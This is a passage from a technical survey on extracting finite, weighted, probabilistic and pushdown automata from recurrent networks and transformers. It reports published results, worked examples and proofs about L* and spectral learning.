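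In each of those failures, the hypothesis and the abstraction agreed perfectly. The safeguards make such failures less likely but do not rule them out. One run in the 2018 experiments, which used the safeguards, ended with a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. Agreement means only that the search found no conflict, and Weiss and colleagues leave a real guarantee to future work.

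### Results on trained networks

Weiss and colleagues trained a network of gated recurrent units (GRUs) on each of the seven Tomita languages, and their method returned the correct DFA for each in under two seconds. But these languages are too easy to show whether the abstraction helps. In the extended version, L* also recovered all seven, in about ten seconds per language, when each equivalence query was answered by testing up to 1,000 random strings.

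Harder tests used random DFAs with ten states over three symbols and a limit of 30 seconds, after which the method returned its latest hypothesis. Six of the nine runs on GRU networks reached the limit. On average, the automata still agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random strings at every length tested up to 1,000. Eight of the automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. By the lower bound, a network whose automaton has more than ten states had not learned the target exactly, although all these networks classified their training sets perfectly. Agreement was lower for the largest LSTM networks, averaging 92% to 94%, and one of their automata had only nine states.

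In 2022, Weiss and colleagues repeated the comparison on 180 newly trained networks. The table shows three groups of ten networks, all trained on languages over three symbols. The percentages measure agreement with the network on random strings of length 1,000.

| Networks | L* with abstraction | k-means clustering | Grid, two intervals per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 dimensions per layer, 5-state targets | 10.8 states, 100%, 7 seconds | 4.5 states, 85%, 49 seconds | 16,868 states, 100%, 100 seconds |
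| LSTM, 100 dimensions per layer, 10-state targets | 23.4 states, 99%, 21 seconds | 12.0 states, 74%, 63 seconds | 83,402 states, unfinished after 500 seconds |
| GRU, 500 dimensions per layer, 10-state targets | 10.0 states, 100%, 12 seconds | 10.0 states, 98%, 93 seconds | 82,378 states, unfinished after 500 seconds |

Clustering worked about as well as L* on the GRU networks with small targets, and much worse on LSTMs. Weiss and colleagues could not explain this difference. The grid can represent a network accurately, as the first row shows, but it used almost 17,000 states for languages that need five. In the 2018 experiments, it often produced over 60,000 states in 1,000 seconds without finishing. These partial automata lacked a complete path for nearly all strings of length 1,000.

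Balanced parentheses show the advantage over random sampling most clearly. In this language, every opening parenthesis needs a matching closing one, and letters from a to z may appear anywhere. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM network on about 44,600 strings each, with nesting up to depth 11, and gave each extraction 400 seconds:

| Network | Counterexamples from | Agreement on the training set | Deepest nesting handled |
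|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

No DFA accepts exactly this language, so L* could only approach it step by step. Almost every hypothesis handled parentheses up to some depth, and the next counterexample extended it by one level. To get from depth 1 to depth 2, L* needs a string such as (()). That string is one of the 614,656 strings of length 4 over the 28 symbols, and the random sampler tried 1,000 strings of each length. On the GRU network, the sampler took 32.6 seconds to find (()i)ma, while the abstraction led to (()) in 1.2 seconds. The abstraction also led to an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, one of several errors the method exposed in networks with perfect training scores.

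However, the 99.98% agreement depends on the choice of test strings. The automata handle eight levels of nesting, and the high agreement implies that few training strings needed more. Agreement could be much lower on a test set of deeply nested strings.

When an extraction is slow, the cause is usually the time spent filling in L*'s table rather than the equivalence queries. Weiss and colleagues ran their method for up to 1,000 seconds on networks that had imperfectly learned languages with ten states and ten symbols. An equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but each of the 1,000-second runs spent at least 314 seconds filling in the growing table for a single revision of the hypothesis. The extra time improved the automata only slightly. A larger alphabet adds more rows to the table for every state. Weiss and colleagues suggest replacing L* with a more efficient learner,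 such as the TTT algorithm.

### Learners that need only verdicts

The abstraction requires access to the network's vectors. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the network as a black box and uses the current hypothesis to choose which strings to test, an approach called model-guided conformance testing. The researchers used it to find counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had produced.

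Extraction that uses only a network's inputs and outputs also works for transformers. In *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) used it to win TAYSIR, a competition in extracting simple models from RNNs and transformers. They used L* and a related algorithm by Kearns and Vazirani (KV). Both arrive at the same automaton if the tests find every counterexample. L* explores more broadly and needs fewer equivalence queries, so it depends less on the quality of the tests. KV needs n rounds to reach n states, and this slow growth makes it easy to stop early when the network's language seems not to be regular.

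Of the eleven yes-or-no networks in the competition, five behaved like regular languages with small DFAs of two to nine states. For one of these, an automaton with eight states scored 100%, but stronger testing produced one with ten. For another network, Muškardin and colleagues found an 18-state automaton without strong testing. It was wrong on only two in a million of the hidden validation strings, yet a more thorough search found many counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially. They suspect that the network was trained on a regular language and failed to generalise to every string. The 18-state automaton may describe that intended language better than it describes the network, much like the automata that Omlin and Giles extracted.

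Three more networks were not regular, but automata extracted from them with 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds of KV had error rates of 0.014% or less. Another network may have learned a language with nested structure, since increasing the DFA from 200 to 7,708 states only reduced its error rate from 0.12% to 0.075%. Muškardin and colleagues found no meaningful structure in the remaining network.

They did this work with AALpy, a free Python library for automata learning. According to its PyPI download page, *An active automata learning library*, AALpy includes L* and KV and offers 13 substitutes for the perfect equivalence query. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) adds a general form of state merging, which learns from a fixed set of examples instead of asking questions. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud also use L* with a recurrent network as the teacher, but they still work with the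 network's vectors, dividing them with hyperplanes (flat boundaries) to answer equivalence queries.

### A computer-checked proof of L*

The guarantee for L* long rested on proofs on paper, separate from the programs that people ran. In November 2026, Mascherbauer and Aichernig, in _A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean_, closed this gap. Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, so their proofs apply directly to a version of L* that runs. They separate what each result requires of the teacher:

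| Result | What the teacher must guarantee |
|---|---|
| L* terminates | The verdicts form a regular language, and every counterexample is genuine |
| The learned DFA is never larger than the minimal DFA | The same |
| The learned DFA accepts exactly the target language | In addition, an equivalence query never succeeds for a wrong DFA |

They also checked whether L* still works without some of Angluin's conditions. One condition is that the set of suffixes must be "suffix-closed", meaning that it contains every ending of each string in it. Suppose the only symbol is a, the target accepts strings of length 2 or more, and the table has the suffix aa but not the suffix a. The empty string and a have the same row, so L* builds a DFA with one rejecting state. This DFA rejects aa, although the table records that the target accepts it.

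A network used as a teacher would have to satisfy Mascherbauer and Aichernig's conditions, though they do not consider neural networks in that role. One can easily ensure that counterexamples are genuine by running the network on each candidate before passing it to L*. Regularity holds for a recurrent network on an actual computer, since it has only finitely many possible vectors. That number is so large, however, that the proof that L* terminates gives no useful bound on how long it will take.

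No teacher built around a network is known to meet the last condition. Even the teacher in Mascherbauer and Aichernig's own demonstration, which tests 500 random strings of length 10 per query, does not meet it. It still led to the correct automaton in their example run, which they could prove afterwards because they had written the target themselves and knew that its minimal DFA had four states. They point out that an established procedure, the W-method, would meet the condition for any target with a known upper limit on its number of states. For a trained network, the only limit known in advance is usually the number of its possible vectors, which is far too large to use.

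## How are probabilities captured?

All the automata so far give yes-or-no verdicts, but many networks output numbers. A classifier may give the probability that a log is malicious, and a language model gives a probability for each possible next symbol. A threshold, such as 0.5, turns these numbers into verdicts that a DFA can reproduce, but it treats 0.51 the same as 0.99. A weighted automaton can preserve this difference because it outputs numbers instead of verdicts.

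### Vectors and matrices instead of single states

A weighted automaton with r states consists of a row vector α of r initial weights, an r × r matrix M(σ) for each symbol σ, and a column vector β of r final weights. To find its value on a string, one multiplies them in order:

f(σ₁σ₂…σₘ) = α M(σ₁) M(σ₂) … M(σₘ) β.

A DFA is the special case in which every entry is 0 or 1, and α and each row of each matrix contain exactly one 1. The running product then always has a single 1, which marks the current state. In general, the product can have weight on every state at once, so the automaton can be in a mixture of states.

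For example, a program might flip a fair coin repeatedly, writing an a on each heads and stopping at the first tails. It writes aⁿ, a string of n a's, with probability f(aⁿ) = (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹. One state is enough to compute f, with α = 1, M(a) = 1/2 and β = 1/2.

### The Hankel matrix

The *Hankel matrix* of f has a row for every prefix u, a column for every suffix v, and the value f(uv) as each entry. It is the table that L* fills in, with numbers in place of verdicts and extended to all strings. For the coin-flipping program, its top left corner is:

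| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix a | Suffix aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| a | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| aa | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |

L* would produce infinitely many states, because it creates one state per distinct row and no two rows are equal. But each row is half the row above it, so the *rank* of the matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows, is 1.

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, credit the central theorem to Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974). A weighted automaton can compute a function f if and only if the Hankel matrix of f has finite rank, and this rank is the smallest number of states such an automaton can have.

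The rank can't exceed the number of states, r. Cutting the product between u and v factors f(uv) into a row vector that depends only on u and a column vector that depends only on v, both of length r. The matrix is therefore a product PS, where P has r columns and S has r rows, so its rank is at most r.

*Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains* (2019) uses the example f(aʲ) = 2ʲ − 1. The first three rows of its Hankel matrix begin (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 7) and (3, 7, 15). From the third row on, each row is three times the previous row minus twice the one before that, so the rank is 2 and two states are enough.

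### The spectral method

The proof of the theorem also shows how to build the automaton from a finite block of the matrix. Ayache and colleagues apply this to networks, using only their outputs:

1. Choose finite sets of prefixes and suffixes. Ayache and colleagues generate random strings, and add all the prefixes of each string to one set and all its suffixes to the other.
2. Run the network to fill a block H with the values f(uv) and, for each symbol σ, another block H(σ) with the values f(uσv).
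3. Choose a number of states r and compute the *truncated singular value decomposition* of H. The full decomposition writes H as a sum of rank-one matrices, from the largest to the smallest, and truncating it keeps only the first r. This gives an approximate factorisation H ≈ PS.
4. Solve for the automaton: α = h S⁺, β = P⁺ k and M(σ) = P⁺ H(σ) S⁺. Here h is the row of H for the empty prefix and k is the column for the empty suffix. The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which gives the best least-squares solution when no exact one exists.

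For the coin-flipping program, the empty string and a are enough as both prefixes and suffixes. H then has rows (1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/8), and factors exactly into the column P = (1, 1/2) and the row S = (1/2, 1/4). Every entry of H(a) is half the corresponding entry of H, so M(a) = 1/2. The other two formulas give α = 1 and β = 1/2, so the result is the original automaton.

Recovery is exact if f has finite rank, the block reaches that rank, and the set of prefixes contains every prefix of its members. A trained network's outputs are noisy, so the block's rank usually keeps growing with its size, and r has to be chosen according to how much detail to keep. Filling the blocks takes many queries, since 800 prefixes, 800 suffixes and 10 symbols give about 7 million entries.

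Ayache and colleagues trained recurrent networks on two real data sets, the spelling of English verbs and readings from fuel sensors in trucks, and on 48 synthetic ones from PAutomaC, a competition in learning probabilistic machines. The machines that generated the synthetic data had 4 to 23 symbols and 6 to 73 states. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts strings better. On the competition's test strings, the extracted automata had almost the same perplexity as the networks for all but two of the synthetic data sets.

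The automata were less reliable at predicting the next symbol. Ayache and colleagues scored how well each automaton ranked the five most likely next symbols, with 1 meaning a ranking as good as the network's own. More than half of the synthetic problems scored above 0.9, but at least eight scored below 0.65. On one problem the perplexities differed by only about 0.1%, yet the best ranking score was 0.57. The ranking scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best over many ranks and block sizes, selected on the same test strings.

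The automata's values also need not be probabilities. At high ranks, the automata for the truck data gave negative values to over 40% of the strings in the evaluation set. Ayache and colleagues treat a negative value as zero, and argue that the network must have considered these strings extremely unlikely, since otherwise the perplexity would have been enormous. This is good enough for a substitute that needs less computation than the network, but less reassuring for someone checking whether a forbidden string has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

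Agarwal and colleagues use the same spectral steps for a one-layer transformer, after rewriting its attention mechanism as a recurrent network.

### Finding counterexamples by regression

The spectral method fixes its strings in advance, whereas Balle and Mohri's weighted version of L* adds strings when a counterexample shows that the automaton is wrong. Its table is closed when every continuation's row is a linear combination of the rows already chosen, while ordinary L* requires the row to be identical to one of them. According to *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (2020), each counterexample raises the rank by one, so a function that needs n states takes at most n counterexamples.

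As before, nobody can answer the equivalence queries exactly for a network. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method that Weiss and colleagues used for DFAs, in which each region of the network's vectors corresponds to one state. A weighted automaton has a running vector instead of a single state, so Okudono and colleagues use regression to fit a function that predicts this vector from the network's vector after both have read the same string.

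The search for a counterexample uses these predictions to prioritise extensions of strings whose predicted vectors are far from those of all the others tried so far. It returns a string as a counterexample if the outputs of the network and the automaton differ by at least 0.05. Otherwise, it adds the string's one-symbol extensions to the queue, unless more than M strings already tried have predicted vectors close to that string's. It stops and treats the two machines as equivalent when the queue is empty or the next string is longer than 20 symbols.

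To test this, Okudono and colleagues trained LSTM networks to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states, 4 to 15 symbols and outputs between 0 and 1. The table compares their search with a breadth-first search that tries up to 500 or 5,000 further strings per query, averaged over eight combinations of size and alphabet:

| Search | Mean squared error against the network | Average time |
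|---|---|---|
| Regression, M = 2 | 0.00055 | 6,625 seconds |
| Regression, M = 5 | 0.00044 | 6,394 seconds |
| Breadth-first, 500 strings | 0.00159 | 1,778 seconds |
| Breadth-first, 5,000 strings | 0.00042 | 6,549 seconds |

An error of 0.00044 means the output is typically off by about 0.02, so the automata are accurate. But breadth-first search did just as well in the same time.

The researchers expected regression to help more when the network had seen only certain kinds of strings. They trained other networks on strings in which a symbol never returns once a different one has followed it. Regression with M = 2 was the most accurate method overall, but its lead came from the largest setting, which had 15 symbols and 20 states. In the other seven settings, its average error was 0.00062, compared with 0.00061 for the longer breadth-first search.

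### Automata with one state at a time

A weighted automaton is hard to read because it can be in a mixture of states and its weights can be negative. A *probabilistic DFA* avoids both problems. It moves between states as a DFA does, and each state has a probability distribution over the next symbol, including a special symbol for stopping. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities along its path, so it cannot be negative.

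*Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) shows that requiring automata to be deterministic, with at most one possible move from each state on a given symbol, can limit the probabilities they capture. Among automata that can't count repetitions in cycles, the deterministic and nondeterministic kinds recognise the same yes-or-no languages, but the deterministic kind can express only some of the probability distributions that the nondeterministic kind can. The paper also proves that the deterministic kind matches a simplified class of transformers, in which each attention step looks at only one earlier position.

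*An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024) gives a learner for targets that a deterministic automaton, which is in one state at a time, can match exactly. But a network's next-symbol distributions rarely repeat exactly, so a learner that requires equality would keep adding states. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) therefore treats two distributions as equal if no symbol's probability differs by more than a tolerance t. It compares next-symbol probabilities because the probabilities of whole strings shrink towards zero as the strings get longer, so any fixed tolerance would make all long strings look alike.

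This kind of equality is not *transitive*. With t = 0.05, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.55, and 0.55 matches 0.60, but 0.50 does not match 0.60. This is a problem for L*, which relies on sorting rows into groups of equals, because the groups depend on which row it starts from.

Weiss and colleagues deal with this by repeatedly splitting clusters. They first group similar rows, then split any cluster whose members move to different clusters on the same symbol. Next they split clusters until all members of each are within t of one another. After this, a symbol may again lead from one cluster to several, so they finish by repeating the first kind of split. Even if the learner runs out of time, the automaton it returns gives each possible next symbol a probability within t of the network's after every prefix in the table. For prefixes outside the table, they rely on samples, with at most 500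 per equivalence query.

They tested the method on LSTM networks and compared it with spectral extraction and with *n-grams*, which predict the next symbol from the last n − 1 symbols alone. The percentages show how often each model's most likely next symbol differed from the network's:

| Network trained on | Probabilistic DFA | Spectral method | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cycle of 9 states | 0% (9 states) | 0% (80 states) | 12.9% |
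| A small synthetic language | 8.0% (962 states) | 26.3% (7 states) | 27.8% |
| The spelling of English verbs | 30.1% (4,999 states) | 45.3% (450 states) | 9.9% |

The learner exactly recovered the structure of the first language, which requires memory of the whole string. An n-gram lacks that memory. On the harder data sets, including the English verbs, n-grams did much better than the probabilistic DFAs. On the six hardest, the DFAs disagreed with the network on 30% to 65% of predictions, even with about 5,000 states, the limit Weiss and colleagues set. The n-grams disagreed on 8% to 44%, using tables with up to about 187,000 entries.

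The choice of tolerance also matters. For one network with 20 symbols, a tolerance of 0.1 led the learner to accept an automaton with a single state, which disagreed with the network on 37.6% of predictions. The average probability of a symbol is only 0.05, so two predictions can have different most likely symbols and still fall within a tolerance of 0.1. Halving the tolerance and no longer ignoring rare strings produced an automaton with 152 states and reduced the disagreement to 9.3%.

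### Fixed classes in place of tolerance

*A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) restores transitivity by fixing the groups in advance. One option is *quantisation*, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals. Two distributions are equivalent if every symbol's probability falls into the same interval in both. With κ = 10, 0.50 and 0.55 are in the interval from 0.5 up to 0.6, and 0.60 is in the next. Every distribution belongs to exactly one group, so the order of comparison no longer matters.

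Quantisation uses arbitrary boundaries, though, so it separates 0.599 from 0.600 but groups 0.500 with 0.599. Weiss and colleagues considered quantisation but thought it might be too harsh near the boundaries for this reason.

Mayr and colleagues also define classes according to the network's use. Some systems flag a log as anomalous if any of its symbols was not among the r symbols to which the network gave the highest probability at that point. For such a system, two distributions can share a class if their top r symbols are the same. In one of their examples, quantisation with κ = 2 keeps all five states of an automaton, comparing the full ranking of symbols reduces them to four, and comparing only the most likely symbol reduces them to three. Under quantisation, the five states' distributions fall into only two classes, but two states are merged only if their distributions also share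 a class after every possible continuation.

Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, prove that fixed classes restore the guarantees of L*. If the classes sort all strings into finitely many groups with the same futures, and every equivalence query gets a correct answer, the learner terminates and returns the smallest possible automaton, whose states and moves are unique. A tolerance may allow several answers. In one of their examples, the tolerance is 0.15 and three states give the symbol *a* probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Grouping the 0.5 state with the 0.6 state produces an automaton with two states, while grouping it with the 0.4 state produces one with three.

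Another of their examples shows a more serious problem with tolerance. A model over the single symbol a continues with probability 0.4 after strings of some lengths and 0.6 after all others, and the gaps between the 0.4s keep growing. An automaton with one state that always continues with probability 0.5 is within 0.15 of this model everywhere. But any method that groups only strings whose futures are within 0.15 of each other needs infinitely many groups, so it cannot find this automaton.

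Quantisation finds it with κ = 3, because 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all lie between 1/3 and 2/3, but κ = 3 only guarantees that probabilities in the same class differ by at most 1/3. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.15, κ must be at least 7, which separates 0.4 from 0.6 and again requires infinitely many states. Fixed classes make the answer unique, but they don't ensure that a finite answer exists at the required precision.

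Quantisation can also group impossible symbols with unlikely ones. With κ = 10, a symbol that can never occur is in the same class as one with a probability of 9%. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, extend the approach to symbols with zero probability, which arise when a program restricts what a language model can output. They compare which symbols are possible as well as how likely they are.

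The equivalence queries remain approximate. Mayr and colleagues accept the learner's i-th automaton if it agrees with the network on a random sample of (i ln 2 − ln δ)/ε strings. The accepted automaton then disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of strings from the same distribution, with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.01, the test needs 530 strings for the first automaton and 1,154 for the tenth.

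### What can be checked afterwards

Suppose that the office assistant's network outputs a probability for each next action, and that the extracted probabilistic DFA has the states *clean* and *holding* from the requirement automaton. The numbers are invented:

| State | r | a | s | n | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| holding | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

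Sending a message from *holding* breaks the rule. Let c and h be the probabilities of ever doing so, starting from *clean* and from *holding*. From *clean*, the program moves to *holding* with probability 0.2 and stays where it is with probability 0.6. From *holding*, it breaks the rule at once with probability 0.02, returns to *clean* with probability 0.5 and stays with probability 0.3. So

c = 0.2h + 0.6c and h = 0.02 + 0.5c + 0.3h.

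The solution is h = 2/45 and c = 1/45, so about 2.2% of all logs contain a violation. The same approach works for any probabilistic DFA and any requirement automaton, with one equation for each reachable pair of states. Pairs from which no violation is reachable get the value zero.

The answer can be very sensitive to the tolerance of the extraction. If each probability may be off by 0.05, the true chance of sending from *holding* could be anything from 0 to 0.07. If only the chance of stopping is adjusted to compensate, the proportion of logs with a violation ranges from 0 to 7.8%. A useful bound on a rare event requires a tolerance that is small compared with the event's probability.

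A probabilistic DFA also makes it easy to check whether the probability of a forbidden action ever exceeds some limit, because only finitely many reachable pairs need checking. In the example, the probability of sending without approval exceeds a limit of 1% whenever the program is in *holding*.

Some questions about general weighted automata remain easy to answer. Ayache and colleagues give a formula for the total value of all continuations of a string. If M is the sum of the matrices for all the symbols, the infinite sum I + M + M² + … equals (I − M)⁻¹ whenever it converges, so solving one linear system gives the total over infinitely many strings. Algorithms can also determine whether two weighted automata assign the same value to every string. If the automata have n₁ and n₂ states and disagree anywhere, they disagree on some string shorter than n₁ + n₂.

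Checking whether a probability can exceed a threshold is much harder. A *probabilistic automaton* in the general sense moves at random between its states as it reads a string, and the value it gives the string is the probability that it ends in an accepting state. It could describe a classifier that outputs the probability that a log is malicious. By a result usually credited to Azaria Paz (1971), no algorithm can always determine whether such an automaton gives at least one string a value above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

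This obstacle disappears if the values are the probabilities of generating each string, so that they add up to 1. To find out whether any string has a probability above p, one can add up the probabilities of all strings up to some length, increasing that length until the total exceeds 1 − p. Every longer string must then have a probability below p, so only the finitely many strings already added up need checking.

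## Can nested structure be recovered?

Brackets, function calls and XML tags must close in the reverse of their opening order, and they can nest to any depth. No DFA can check this nesting without a depth limit, because it would need a separate state for each number of opening brackets, as with Rabin and Scott's strings of 0s.

A pushdown automaton can check nested brackets with finitely many states because it also has a stack, a list that it can change only at the top. Each move may depend on the current state, the next symbol and the top of the stack. The automaton pushes every opening bracket onto the stack. At every closing bracket, it removes the top one and rejects if the two don't match or the stack is already empty. It accepts if the stack is empty at the end. On ( [ ) ] it rejects at the third symbol, because the top of the stack is a square bracket.

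A DFA can track nested brackets only up to a fixed depth, with one state for each possible content of the stack. In *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993) count (Nᴸ⁺¹ − 1)/(N − 1) possible contents for N ≥ 2 kinds of bracket and depth up to L. For depth up to 8, the DFA needs nine states for one kind of bracket, 511 for two and 87,381 for four, plus a rejecting state in each case.

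This is why, when Weiss and colleagues ran L* on networks trained on balanced parentheses, it returned a series of growing DFAs, most of them correct to a greater nesting depth than the last. The series depends on good counterexamples. In a bachelor's thesis, Zuurmond answered equivalence queries by random sampling and found that L* learned regular languages accurately but did poorly on networks trained on context-free languages, the class that pushdown automata recognise.

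### The rule behind the series

Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, look for a pattern in the series of extracted DFAs. If each DFA extends the previous one by the same kind of addition, they can infer a rule from the additions, and applying that rule without limit generates the whole language.

The simplest example is aⁿbⁿ, the strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The table leaves out the rejecting state, and any move not listed leads there.

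| DFA | Strings accepted | Moves added |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | ab | start to 1 on a; 1 to end on b |
| A₂ | ab, aabb | 1 to 2 on a; 2 to 3 on b; 3 to end on b |
| A₃ | ab, aabb, aaabbb | 2 to 4 on a; 4 to 5 on b; 5 to 3 on b |

A₁ is a single piece, an a move followed by a b move, which meet at state 1. The first two moves added in A₂ copy that piece and are attached at state 1. The third copies the existing b move out of state 1, so that the outer b still follows the inner ab. A₃ repeats the addition at state 2, the middle of the new copy. The rule is that another ab may go between the a and the b of any existing ab.

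The algorithm follows both DFAs from their starting states and marks the states that the same strings reach in each. The unmarked states in the larger DFA are the added piece. Yellin and Weiss prove that if a set of rules generates the series and contains nothing superfluous, it is the only such set and their algorithm finds it.

They then convert the rules to a *context-free grammar*, a list of replacements for placeholders. For aⁿbⁿ, it simplifies to two replacements for one placeholder S:

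S → ab and S → aSb.

Applying the second replacement twice and then the first gives aaabbb. For ordinary brackets, the piece is a loop that returns to its starting state, so pairs can appear side by side as well as nested.

Series from real networks are messier than this. The first few DFAs usually have the wrong structure, and later ones contain pieces that come from the network's errors or from the way L* works. These stray pieces rarely recur, so Yellin and Weiss discard any piece that appears as an addition fewer than two times. They work out the starting rules last, from the final DFA.

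### Fifteen languages

To test the method, Yellin and Weiss chose 15 languages that their rules can express. For each, they drew 10,000 strings from a grammar, divided them into training and validation sets, and trained a two-layer LSTM with a hidden size of 10. The networks were language models trained only on valid strings, so they did not directly accept or reject strings. Yellin and Weiss counted a string as accepted if the network gave no symbol a probability below a threshold and gave stopping at the end a probability above it. They limited each extraction to 1,000 seconds.

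| Languages | Correct grammar | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the form XⁿYⁿ | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Five with freely nested delimiters | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Four variants, such as brackets with neutral symbols between them | 3 | 0 | 1 |

For aⁿbⁿ, L* produced 18 DFAs, and the piece ab received 16 votes. Other successes had much less support. For one kind of bracket mixed with neutral symbols, the algorithm found six candidate pieces in nine DFAs, and only one survived, with two votes.

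Three of the four incorrect grammars were for languages whose pieces included a choice with at least one alternative longer than a single letter, such as "ab or cd". L* added the alternatives at different steps. In one series, *ef* appeared in the seventh DFA and its alternative *gh* only in the eighth, and the algorithm could not combine the two steps into one rule. In the same series, one long counterexample added almost 30 states at once, and the algorithm could not derive any rules from them. The algorithm had no trouble with a language whose choice was between single letters.

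The fourth incorrect grammar was for brackets with optional insertions, either the symbol d or the sequence abc. The extracted DFAs required a single d between every pair of delimiters, and the resulting grammar did not keep the brackets balanced. The partly correct grammar, for three kinds of bracket, lacked some combinations that had appeared too rarely in the series. It also contained one false replacement, because an erroneous piece had appeared twice. A higher threshold removed that error, but higher thresholds often removed correct pieces too.

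The score of 10 out of 15 probably overstates how well the method works. Two of the successes had failed at first because L* applied several rules in one step, and Yellin and Weiss then added a technique for that case. They also report how other vote thresholds performed on these languages, and they had no separate set of languages for testing the final version.

### Checking a grammar against a requirement

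A grammar is appealing partly because some questions about it can be answered for strings of every length. For example, an algorithm can always determine whether every string that a context-free grammar generates meets a requirement written as a DFA. For each nonterminal in the grammar, the algorithm works out which DFA states can be reached from which others by reading a string that the nonterminal generates.

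Suppose the requirement for aⁿbⁿ is that no a may follow a b. Its automaton has the states *first* (no b so far), *second* (at least one b, and no a after it) and *bad*. The string ab takes the automaton from *first* to *second*. In aSb, the opening a keeps it in *first*, S can take it to *second*, and the closing b keeps it there. This adds no new pair of states, so no string that the grammar generates reaches *bad*. The procedure always finishes because there are finitely many pairs of states. Khmelnitsky and colleagues' requirement for XML tags is also a DFA, so an algorithm could check it in the same way.

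By a classical theorem, no algorithm can determine for every pair of context-free grammars whether they generate the same language, or whether the first language is contained in the second. Yellin and Weiss judged by inspection whether each extracted grammar was correct, and no program could do this for all context-free grammars.

### Where the proof stops applying

Both replacements for S add one a and one b, so every string of the grammar has as many a's as b's. This property holds for the grammar, but it must fail for any recurrent network on an actual computer that accepts all of aⁿbⁿ. The network has finitely many possible vectors, so for some i < j it holds the same vector after i a's as after j a's. It then gives the same answer in both cases, whatever follows. If it accepts aⁱbⁱ, it also accepts aʲbⁱ, which has too many a's. It can avoid this error only by rejecting aⁱbⁱ, which is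 a valid string.

This argument guarantees failure only at an extremely large depth. A two-layer LSTM with ten units per layer carries 40 numbers from step to step, which at 32 bits each can form 2¹²⁸⁰ different vectors. Trained networks fail much sooner. Yellin and Weiss cite experiments by Bernardy, who tested several recurrent designs on bracket strings up to twice as long as those in training. Accuracy on strings outside the training range varied from about 60% to above 90%.

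Yellin and Weiss see the difference between the grammar and the network as an advantage. They want the rule that the network has partly learned, and they suggest using the grammar to classify strings too deeply nested for the network. Their method needs only a short series of DFAs, which describe shallow strings, so it can recover the right grammar from a network that is unreliable on deep ones. The grammar's predictions for deeper strings all depend on the assumption that the series would continue in the same way.

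They also compared each extracted grammar with the one that generated the training data, but did not measure how often the extracted grammar agreed with the network. The ten successes are therefore evidence of accuracy, not fidelity. As with Omlin and Giles's automata, the extracted grammar may be closer to the intended language than the network is, so a proof about the grammar may not hold for the network.

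A depth limit makes the problem more manageable. If a system never receives input nested more than eight deep, the grammar has to match the network only to that depth. A large enough DFA then describes the permitted inputs equally well, and the grammar's remaining advantage is that it is much shorter. A small network can be exact within such a limit. Yellin and Weiss cite a theoretical result that k kinds of bracket nested up to m deep require only 3m⌈log k⌉ − m hidden units, which is 2m for two kinds. This result does not establish whether training finds such a solution.

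### Networks with a stack of their own

Another way to handle unlimited depth is to give the network an external stack. Sun and colleagues built a recurrent network that reads the top of the stack at every step and then pushes, pops or does nothing. Gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to have small effects, but an ordinary stack changes abruptly, so they used an analog stack, in which each stored symbol has a continuously variable length. Whether the network accepts an input depends on its final state and on what remains on the stack.

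Rounding the trained network's states and stack actions to discrete values yielded a pushdown automaton. This worked for balanced parentheses, for 1ⁿ0ⁿ and, with a modified design, for a deterministic version of the palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. The extracted automata were identical or equivalent to those that defined the training languages, so they were correct for strings of any length. This result, too, applies to the rounded machine, but the analog network could still drift on long strings as small errors in the stored lengths add up.

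Mali, Ororbia and Giles (2019), in *The Neural State Pushdown Automata*, used a digital stack and rounded the state neurons to 0 or 1 while the network ran, so much less rounding was needed afterwards. Such networks were hard to train. For languages with two kinds of bracket, it was critical to build in some of the grammar's rules before training, and many networks without these rules failed to converge, including some with a stack.

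*Investigating backpropagation alternatives* (2021) reports that recurrent networks without external memory could not recognise two-bracket languages. Yet Yellin and Weiss extracted the correct two-bracket grammar from an LSTM with no stack. Both results can hold if that LSTM handled shallow strings well enough to yield the first automata in the series but would have failed on deeper ones. Stack rules cannot be extracted directly from such a network because it has no separate stack.

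### Brackets as trees

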